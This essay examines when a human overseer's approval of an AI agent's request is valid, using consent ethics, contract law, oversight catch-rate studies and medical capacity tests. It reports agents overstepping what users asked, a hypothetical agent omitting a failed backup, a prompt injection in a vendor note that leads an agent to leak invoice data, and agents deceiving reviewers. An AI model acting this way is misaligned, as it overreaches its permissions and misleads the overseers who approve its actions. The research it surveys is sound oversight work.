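# When a Human Overseer's Approval of an AI Request Counts as Valid

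## What does a valid approval mean when an AI agent asks for permission?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It can run commands, edit files, change database records or spend money. Before some of these actions, the agent sends an approval request, which describes the action, and waits for a person, the overseer, to approve or refuse it. Organisations then treat a recorded yes as human authorisation. An approval is valid if it justifies treating the action as authorised, whether or not the action turns out well. Its validity depends on the overseer's state at the time, what she knew, how the agent presented the request and exactly what she agreed to.

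Agent developers already describe approval in terms of consent. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". By the standard's convention, only a capitalised MUST binds developers, and this one is in lower case. The protocol also has no technical means of enforcing it. For tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends always having a human in the loop who can refuse.

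### How an approval request works

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, when the model calls a tool that needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending action with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the action, and the same run resumes from the saved state. The review can take a second or a week. In OpenAI's sample program, a support agent tries to cancel a customer's order, and the code prints the name of the pending action and approves it on the next line. That line is presumably a placeholder for a real interface, but it shows that the mechanism requires only an answer, which OpenAI says may come from "a person or policy."

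When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses to ask for permission, it shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four options. The overseer can approve the command, approve it and stop further questions about commands of that kind, approve it and hand later reviews over to software, or refuse. Stopping further questions creates a standing permission, a single approval that covers a class of future actions.

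The overseer can also attach a comment to an approval or a refusal. A comment on a refusal goes to the model as the reason for it, which the model takes into account as it continues. But a comment on an approval reaches the model only after the action has run, so an engineer who types "check the backup first" beside her yes has not made her approval conditional. To impose that condition, she has to refuse and state it in the comment.

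Organisations can export a log of these decisions. According to Anthropic, each entry includes the time, the tool, whether the request was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision, such as a person's one-off approval or a rule in a settings file. The text of a shell command appears only if someone has turned that detail on. The time the agent spent waiting for the person appears only in a separate tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar exports for the company's own coding agent. The ordinary record can therefore show that someone approved a request, and sometimes what the command was, but not what the person had read or understood.

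Fewer of these requests now reach a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start ordinary sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

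### One command, a plan, or finished work

The narrowest approval an overseer can give is for a single command, where she sees one step and permits only that step. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent researches a task and writes a proposal before it edits anything. The overseer can rewrite the proposal, send the agent back to planning, or accept. When she accepts, she also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. She can keep approving each edit separately, or she can let the agent proceed with the classifier as reviewer. If she chooses the classifier, she has approved a purpose and a method but left the individual commands to software. People do seem to treat plans and commands differently. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests.

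When a human reviews finished work, the agent has already acted. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, for example, receive pull requests, which are packages of code changes that someone must accept before they join the main codebase. This works well where a change can wait. The reviewer authorises the merge, but not every command the agent ran to produce the changes. If one of those commands deleted live data, her review can only establish what happened.

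Approval of a goal can also be mistaken for approval of whatever the agent does to achieve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* analyses dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. In most of the cases the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as covering the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which does not mention a force-push, an operation that overwrites the code's existing history. A person reading the log afterwards could make the same mistake.

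### Good, authorised, decided, answered for

When an overseer approves an AI agent's request, we can ask whether the action was good, whether she had the authority to approve it, whether she really decided, and who is responsible for the result. These questions are separate, so the same approval can be satisfactory on one and not on another.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses the example of a borrowed car to show that an action can be permitted and still be wrong. A traveller late for a flight asks to take a friend's car, and the friend agrees, which releases the traveller from a duty not to take it. Yet if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car, taking it may still be wrong all things considered. An action can also turn out fine without valid approval. An engineer who approves requests without reading them will mostly approve harmless ones,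 even though nobody decided whether to allow them. Outcomes are therefore weak evidence of whether an approval was valid.

Authority depends on who gave the overseer the power to approve a request and how far that power extends. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, discusses this for shopping agents under European law. A representative can bind the person they represent only within the powers granted to them. An act beyond those powers is generally unenforceable unless the other party had good reason to believe the representative had the power. Rida gives the example of an electronic certificate that lets one party spend up to €100 on another's behalf. The same reasoning applies to the employee who supervises the agent. An engineer with a password for the billing system can change the system, but her employer decides whether she may approve deleting customer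 data. She may lack that authority even if she is well informed and alert.

Rida holds that the agent is never liable, because it has no legal personality. Claims go to people and companies, including the business that designed the interface and the supplier of the tool, so someone who never saw the request can be responsible. Someone may be liable even when the approval was valid. For example, a company may owe its customers compensation for lost records however carefully its engineer considered the request.

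### Consent and its usual conditions

Whether the overseer really decided is the hardest of the four to determine from a record, and the idea of consent bears on it most directly. Philosophers treat consent as an act that changes what other people may do. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd compares consent, which creates rights for others, with promising, which creates obligations for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one party as consenting to another party's doing something "under a certain description". The description matters for approval requests because the agent usually writes it. If an overseer approves the removal of an unused column and the column turns out to be in use, it is at least doubtful that she agreed to what the agent did.

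Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. Renzo describes one view on which a person consents by forming a certain state of mind, such as an intention to waive a right, and another on which she must also communicate it. On both views, a keypress is not enough by itself. But people who rely on consent need some way of knowing what they may do, and a company cannot observe its engineer's state of mind.

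Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. Autonomous authorisation is a person's own informed and uncontrolled decision to let something happen. Effective consent is whatever satisfies the rules of the institution that asks for it, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can sign the form without autonomously authorising the treatment. Likewise, an overseer's logged yes to an AI agent's request is effective consent under the software's rules, but when it also counts as autonomous authorisation remains an open question.

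Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent. The patient must have capacity, meaning she can make this particular decision when she has to make it; she must have the relevant information; and she must choose voluntarily, without coercion or other controlling influence. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, stress that besides having capacity and choosing voluntarily, a person must understand what she is authorising. Other writers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. A recommendation is a normal part of the process, and the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress include one in their list of the elements of consent, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*. An AI agent therefore does nothing improper merely by recommending approval.

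These conditions apply more strictly to an approval than to a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's refusal of surgery often stands even when she lacks the capacity or information to authorise it. Agent software has a similar asymmetry. If a user dismisses a prompt without answering, Claude Code treats that as a refusal, and OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to block the action if the review times out. The parallel with medicine is far from exact, though, because a patient decides about her own body, while an overseer usually decides about things that belong to somebody else.

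### Void and voidable

A defective agreement can still have legal effect. Contract law distinguishes void acts, which never had effect, from voidable ones, which have effect until the affected party sets them aside. The Business Professor's *Voidability of a Contract* gives the example of a contract to buy illegal drugs, which is void, so neither side ever owed the other anything, however freely they agreed. A car sale to a minor is voidable. The seller has to deliver the car, as Chest of Books' *Void Versus Voidable Contracts* explains, but the buyer may refuse it or confirm the deal on coming of age.

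According to a dictionary entry on vLex, fraud, misrepresentation, duress and undue influence can all make a contract voidable, and a victim of fraud who later learns the full facts may choose to confirm the contract. An approval could also be void or voidable. If an agent asks an overseer to let it falsify the accounts, her approval looks void, because nobody in her position could authorise that. If she approved a legitimate action because of a misleading description, her approval seems voidable, since she might well stand by it once she knew the truth. But setting aside a contract works because money and goods can usually be returned, whereas some of the things agents do cannot be undone.

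### The billing database

A hypothetical case combines these issues. Late in the day, an AI agent sends an engineer its sixtieth approval request since the morning, asking to delete a column from a live billing database. This would remove one kind of entry from every customer's record. The agent recommends approval and says that a backup exists, but doesn't mention that last night's backup failed. Waiting until the next morning would do little harm, but the engineer approves the request in four seconds.

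The case is realistic. Anthropic's internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than users intended includes attempts to run migrations, which are scripted changes to a database's structure or contents, against a production database. If the invented agent had been Claude Code with standard log settings, the exported entry would show that a person gave the command one-time approval, but it would omit the failed backup and the four seconds.

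Would the engineer have caught the problem if this had been the first request of the day? Was she still able to make this decision after fifty-nine others, and should the answer depend on how much the deletion could destroy? If knowing about the failed backup would have changed her mind, should the agent have told her, should the software that displays the request have shown it, or should she have checked for herself? The agent recommended approval and left out a reason to refuse. Does it matter whether the omission was deliberate, or how strongly such recommendations sway people in general? If she had clicked "don't ask again" at ten that morning and the deletion had gone through without a prompt, would anyone have approved it? Her employer, its customers and a regulator may each want to know whether her approval counts, and they may need different answers. Why was a tired engineer asked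 to decide at all, when the deletion could have waited until morning?

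## How often do people catch a dangerous request?

The engineer in the billing-database case approved a deletion that she would probably have refused if she had known about the backup. To see how common such mistakes are, researchers measure the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse. In recent experiments with AI agents, it ranged from about 14% to 76% and seemed to depend heavily on how often dangerous requests appeared and what the reviewer could see.

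### Anthropic's experiment

The lowest of these figures comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approval never ran anything harmful.

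Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop may overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Testers also missed most of the early commands, so the billing engineer might well have approved a dangerous request first thing in the morning.

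Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change it was announcing in the same article. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, which probably lowered the catch rate, since an engineer whose customers' data is at risk has more reason to read the commands. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it. Because each tester was given only one planted command, the experiment can't show whether a careful minority would refuse nearly every dangerous command or everyone catches about one in seven. An employer would want to know which, because choosing its overseers well could solve much of the problem only in the first case.

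### How much a yes lowers the risk

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. The company takes a rate this high as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of plans, which is more suggestive because it shows that they do push back on some of what an agent proposes. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and a single command leaves less room for such preferences.

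The catch rate makes it possible to estimate how much safer a request is once somebody has approved it. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous. From the experiment, the probability that a reviewer approves a dangerous request is 0.864. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers approved safe commands, so the calculation borrows 0.97 from the usage data as an assumption. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

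P(dangerous | yes) = (0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089

An approval lowers the estimated risk from 1% to about 0.89%. A refusal is more informative, since it raises the estimate from 1% to about 4.4%. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, an approval lowers the estimate only to 0.98%.

These numbers apply when nothing is known about a reviewer except that she approved the request, which is all an ordinary log records. They don't show that any particular approval was careless. An engineer who reads the command, checks the backup and then approves has made a decision, regardless of what her colleagues do. But a reviewer who would have approved a plainly dangerous command in its place wasn't judging the request's content, and the log doesn't show her employer which kind of approval it got.

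### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic also compared the testers' and the classifier's decisions on each command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

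If a refusal from either the testers or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, against 15% of those it blocked. A plausible reason is that the commands it missed looked less dangerous.

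The classifier's 89% also applies only to these commands. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and that version missed 17% of them. The company wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared the two modes in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of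 the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or above for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence concerns people's real work, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Users who followed Anthropic's advice on high-stakes infrastructure would have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual approval would show more harm even if they reviewed requests well. The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode figure would be lower without the mode being any safer.

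### Experiments with better results

People did considerably better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which recruited participants from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They refused 59.6% of these extra actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their decisions also varied with the extra action, as 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been valid, because a traveller can decide on the spot that she wants the airport called, and her yes then authorises the call even though she hadn't asked for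 it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were malicious. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect approved 24.2%.

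With the better prompt, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the benefit came simply from supplying the facts, since a plain chronological log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The remaining difference between the log and the better prompt could be due to chance.

The table applies the earlier calculation to these results, again starting from a risk of 1%.

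| Study | Dangerous or unrequested actions | Catch rate | Safe or necessary actions approved | Risk after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | 97% (assumed) | 0.89% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% | 94.1% | 0.43% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 50% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 0.28% |

The last three rows probably overstate how well reviewers catch dangerous requests. When two in five requests are bad, people soon learn to expect them, and they would probably be less alert if only one in a hundred were bad. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare.

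Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players looked for dangerous commands from a coding agent, approving or denying each command under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. But players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. People who choose to play such a game are hardly typical, and they knew it was a test. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's testers suggests that many people who can recognise a dangerous command will approve one when they aren't expecting it.

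### Why people miss dangerous requests

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence is better for some of the causes they describe than for others.

Of the explanations for why people miss dangerous requests, repetition has the most support. After answering many prompts, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.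 That extra care would protect users where it matters most, but Anthropic's result gives some reason to doubt that most users take it.

Checking less can also be reasonable if the agent has proved reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written code fell over the same period. But they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of AI code review, found a behavioural sign of habituation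 but no matching decline in the language of the reviews.

A visible failure can restore attention, though perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, so they only suggest that attention fades this quickly.

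Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers missed many commands early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, probably accounts for some of the rest. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check a web-browsing agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they became more confident when they missed an error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden defect in place. An overseer's sincere belief that she checked properly is therefore poor evidence that she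 did.

The deception can also come from the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 participants in which only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

Care in reviewing code also doesn't carry over to approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who reported none (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for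 how often and how long people had used agents.

Even an alert and sceptical reader would miss some dangerous requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 user reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The billing engineer had the same difficulty because the request did not mention the failed backup.

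She might have known about the backup anyway if she had been doing the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues apply the point to AI agents. An approver needs situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening and what it means, but she sees separate requests while the agent carries out a multi-step plan. To refuse the invoice file, she would have to know how the agent had made it.

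The loss of skill is harder to establish. Skill seems to help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. But this doesn't show that using agents makes programmers less skilled. To support that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own decline and on a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether engineers get worse at judging commands. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write the kind of request that a tired person accepts, but they give no evidence that this has happened.

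They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. Still, there is some sign of adaptation. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be supervising the agent as closely as before, but they no longer approve each action separately.

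## Is the overseer able to decide? Tests of capacity from medicine

A low catch rate doesn't show whether the people who approved dangerous requests were able to do better. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient accepts or refuses treatment, because the decision counts only if the patient has the capacity to make it. The tests of capacity that doctors and courts use help clarify whether the billing engineer was still able to decide after fifty-nine earlier requests.

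### Four abilities

In 1988, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities that a patient may need: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to her own situation, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice. *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006) traces all four to American statutes and court decisions. Every jurisdiction seems to require a choice and some understanding. Many also require appreciation, and reasoning is the least common requirement.

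A patient can understand the facts about a treatment without appreciating how they apply to him. In one Massachusetts case, a man with schizophrenia understood the risks of taking his medication but did not believe he was ill, so the court found that he could not appreciate the risks of refusing it. But appreciation doesn't require agreement with the doctor. Another Massachusetts court let a woman refuse the amputation of a gangrenous leg because she accurately believed that she had gangrene and would probably die without the operation.

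Berg and her co-authors count reasoning as sound if the conclusion follows from the patient's own premises. A man who refuses a drug because he thinks it will shrink him to microscopic size, and doesn't want that, reasons well but fails the test of appreciation because he is wrong about what the drug would do to him. A patient fails to express a choice if she can't communicate one or changes her mind so often that nobody can act on it.

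Clinicians can assess all four with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi introduced in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). It is a semi-structured interview that takes 20 to 25 minutes, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review. In the research instruments from which it developed, the interviewer tested understanding by explaining the disorder, the recommended treatment, its benefits and risks, and an alternative, then asking the patient to put the information in her own words. The interviewer tested reasoning by having her choose a treatment in a hypothetical case and explain the choice.

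Appreciation was harder to test, because a patient can have good reasons to doubt a treatment. If patients denied that treatment could help, the interviewer described a hypothetical situation in which their reason no longer applied. For example, a patient who thought he was too ill to benefit was asked to imagine a drug that helped 90% of people as ill as he was. Only patients who still saw no possible value in treatment received no credit.

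The MacArthur researchers used these instruments to test 249 hospital patients and 249 people from the community. Of the patients with schizophrenia, 28% scored in the impaired range on understanding, 22.6% on appreciation and 24% on reasoning, but 52% did so on at least one of the three, because each test identified a partly different group of patients. Among the patients with schizophrenia who understood the information adequately, 24.1% still had impaired appreciation. Berg and colleagues call the cut-off for impairment (roughly the lowest 5% of all scores) arbitrary, so these figures don't show how many patients lacked capacity. But they suggest that a comprehension quiz alone would miss many people who have trouble deciding.

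### The same abilities in an overseer

Each ability corresponds to something an employer could ask about the billing engineer.

| Ability | Question about a patient | Question about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can she explain the treatment and its risks in her own words? | Can she explain what the deletion removes and what would happen without a backup? |
| Appreciation | Does she accept that she is ill and that treatment might help? | Does she accept that this deletion, tonight, could go wrong? |
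| Reasoning | Can she compare the treatments in the light of what matters to her? | Can she compare deleting now with waiting until morning? |
| Expressing a choice | Can she reach a decision and communicate it? | Can she refuse, or have someone check the backup first? |

Appreciation is probably the ability most at risk late in the day. An engineer who has approved fifty-nine requests without trouble may know that agents make mistakes and still not consider that the sixtieth might be one. Her appreciation is nevertheless intact in the clinical sense. The man with schizophrenia held to his belief against the evidence, whereas her expectation comes from experience and is usually correct, and she would presumably change her mind at once if someone told her that the backup had failed.

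Expressing a choice depends partly on the software. A patient can agree to surgery only under local anaesthetic, but an engineer using Claude Code can impose a condition only by refusing the request.

### The Mental Capacity Act

Sections 1 to 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* set out the test of capacity for England and Wales. An adult must be assumed to have capacity unless someone proves, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her decide have failed. She is unable to decide if she can't understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate her decision. "Use or weigh" covers much of what Appelbaum and Grisso call appreciation and reasoning.

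Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. An engineer who does not remember the deletion a week later may still have had capacity when she approved it. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding, so she would need to know that waiting until morning would do little harm. Waiting might also be the practicable step that enables her to decide well.

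In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court contrasts three ways of judging capacity. An assessor can judge by outcome, treating a decision as incompetent because she disagrees with it, by status, such as age or diagnosis, or by function, which means whether this person can make this decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 broadly takes the functional approach. Companies that deploy agents often rely on status, since they let anyone with an administrator's account approve an administrator's actions. After an accident, they may be tempted to judge by outcome. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends a test closer to function, in which oversight rules require reviewers to have demonstrated that they can override the system, as well as to be present.

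A functional test has to be specific to a decision and a time, because a person may be able to make one choice but not another, or to make it in the morning but not at night. A patient may be able to agree to a blood test but not to weigh up heart surgery. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* cites earlier research in which physicians commonly made the mistake of assuming that capacity is all or nothing. By the same reasoning, an engineer's good judgement about test files is little evidence that she can judge a change to a live database, and passing an assessment in January wouldn't show that she could decide at the end of a long day in June.

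### Consequences for other people

*JB* is also helpful because an overseer's decisions mostly affect other people. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a person must understand how his decision could affect someone else. JB, a 38-year-old autistic man, wanted to have sexual relations. He understood the mechanics, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and his own right to refuse. He did not understand that the other person must be able to consent and must keep consenting throughout.

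The first judge asked whether JB could consent to sexual relations, and held that he had capacity. The Court of Appeal instead asked whether he could decide to "engage in" sexual relations, which he would be initiating, and so counted the other person's consent as relevant information. JB's lawyer argued before the Supreme Court that the Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in doubt, and that protecting the public is a matter for criminal law. The court disagreed, holding that foreseeable consequences include those for other people and that, on the available information, JB was unable to make the decision. It returned the case to the first judge for reconsideration, without making a final declaration.

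How the decision is described matters just as much for an approval request. If the engineer is deciding whether to permit a database command, she may need to know only what the command does. But if she is deciding whether to remove information from every customer's record, she must also understand what customers could lose. The second description seems better because it covers the people the deletion could harm. The Supreme Court also insisted that the relevant information depends on the specific facts, which on the night of the deletion included a failed backup.

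The court warned against requiring more foresight, or a more refined analysis, than people with full capacity apply to the same decision. An overseer approving a deletion should be able to understand that customers may lose records, but not necessarily to foresee every legal claim that might follow.

### How reliable are the tests?

Trained assessors who use the MacCAT-T usually agree. Western University's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* summarises the original comparison, in which three raters scored 20 patients and 20 people from the community. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* also reports excellent agreement. But agreement between raters doesn't show that the interview measures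 enough. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticises it for testing mainly intellectual abilities and neglecting the role of emotion in decisions. Goldberg, in *How Bioethics and Case Law Diverge in Assessments of Mental Capacity*, doubts that four criteria taken from case law are enough at the bedside.

Without a structured test, clinicians miss most patients who lack the capacity to make medical decisions. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy elderly people, and clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it. They seldom judged a patient incapable who had capacity. A finding of incapacity was 7.9 times as likely for a patient who lacked capacity as for one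 who had it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what it means when a clinician notices nothing wrong. The clinician wrongly flags about 5% of patients who have capacity (0.42 / 7.9), so on a ward where 26% lack it:

P(lacks capacity | not flagged) = (0.26 × 0.58) / (0.26 × 0.58 + 0.74 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18

About one in six patients not flagged as lacking capacity would still lack it. With the structured questions of the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, the instrument that Sessums and colleagues recommend, the estimate falls to about 7%.

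Newer work gives little reason to think that doctors have become better at recognizing incapacity. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* still relies on the 26% and 42% figures. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of acute medical wards, 14 of the 52 patients who lacked capacity were identified only when a psychiatrist examined them. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* attributes the 42% figure to eight studies and says that doctors may miss incapacity or be reluctant to diagnose it.

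An overseer's manager is in a worse position than these doctors to judge capacity, because a doctor talks to the patient, while a manager may see only a log. Interviewing an overseer before each approval would also be impractical, since 20-minute interviews about sixty requests would take 20 hours. A company could test overseers on sample requests from time to time, or question them before a few serious actions, but for most approvals it would have to presume capacity, as the Act does.

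### Should higher stakes demand more ability?

Any test of capacity can wrongly credit someone with capacity or wrongly deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes both errors as moral failures, because the first leaves the person unprotected and the second takes away her power to direct her own life. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that how to weigh these errors depends on what the patient stands to lose. On their risk-related standard, a patient needs only a low level of ability if her choice has a much better balance of expected benefit and risk than the alternatives, a moderate level if the balance is about equal, and a high level if it is much worse.

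Berg and colleagues find this persuasive. They also describe an American Psychiatric Association proposal that sets a deliberately low standard for people who want to admit themselves to a psychiatric hospital. The patient has to know that he is entering a hospital for treatment and may not be able to leave at once. He could qualify even if he believed that ultraviolet waves from the ceiling lights would make the treatment work. The association's reasons were that the risk is low, that a professional independently confirms the choice, and that society has an interest in letting people seek help.

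The risk-related standard has the awkward result that a patient may have enough ability to accept a safe operation likely to save her life but not enough to refuse it, even though the options and information are the same. Wicclair (1991), in *Patient decision-making capacity and risk*, is one of the standard's main critics. He accepts that risky treatments are often harder to understand, and that harder decisions take more ability. But then the reason for requiring more ability is the difficulty of the decision, which applies equally to accepting and refusing. Critics also worry about paternalism, since a doctor who dislikes a refusal could keep raising the standard until the patient fails. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* avoids the asymmetry between accepting and refusing by defining competence as the ability to carry out certain mental tasks, whatever the patient then decides.

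Defenders can reply that accepting and refusing have different consequences, so a mistake in one may be far worse than a mistake in the other. That is true, but to properly accept an operation, a patient also needs to know what would happen if she refused it. The greater harm from a mistake may be better understood as a reason to demand stronger proof of the required ability while keeping that ability the same. The Supreme Court quotes official guidance that understanding is "even more important" when consequences could be grave, which is compatible with either view.

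The requests that are hardest for an overseer to understand are often not the most dangerous. A command that erases a disk is easy to understand but could be disastrous, while a harmless script may be unintelligible. If danger alone raised the required ability, only an expert could approve erasing a disk, even though a beginner can understand what that means. For the disk command, an employer needs better evidence that the overseer noticed what she was approving, such as her own statement of which disk will be erased. The unintelligible script needs a more skilled reviewer, even if little is at stake.

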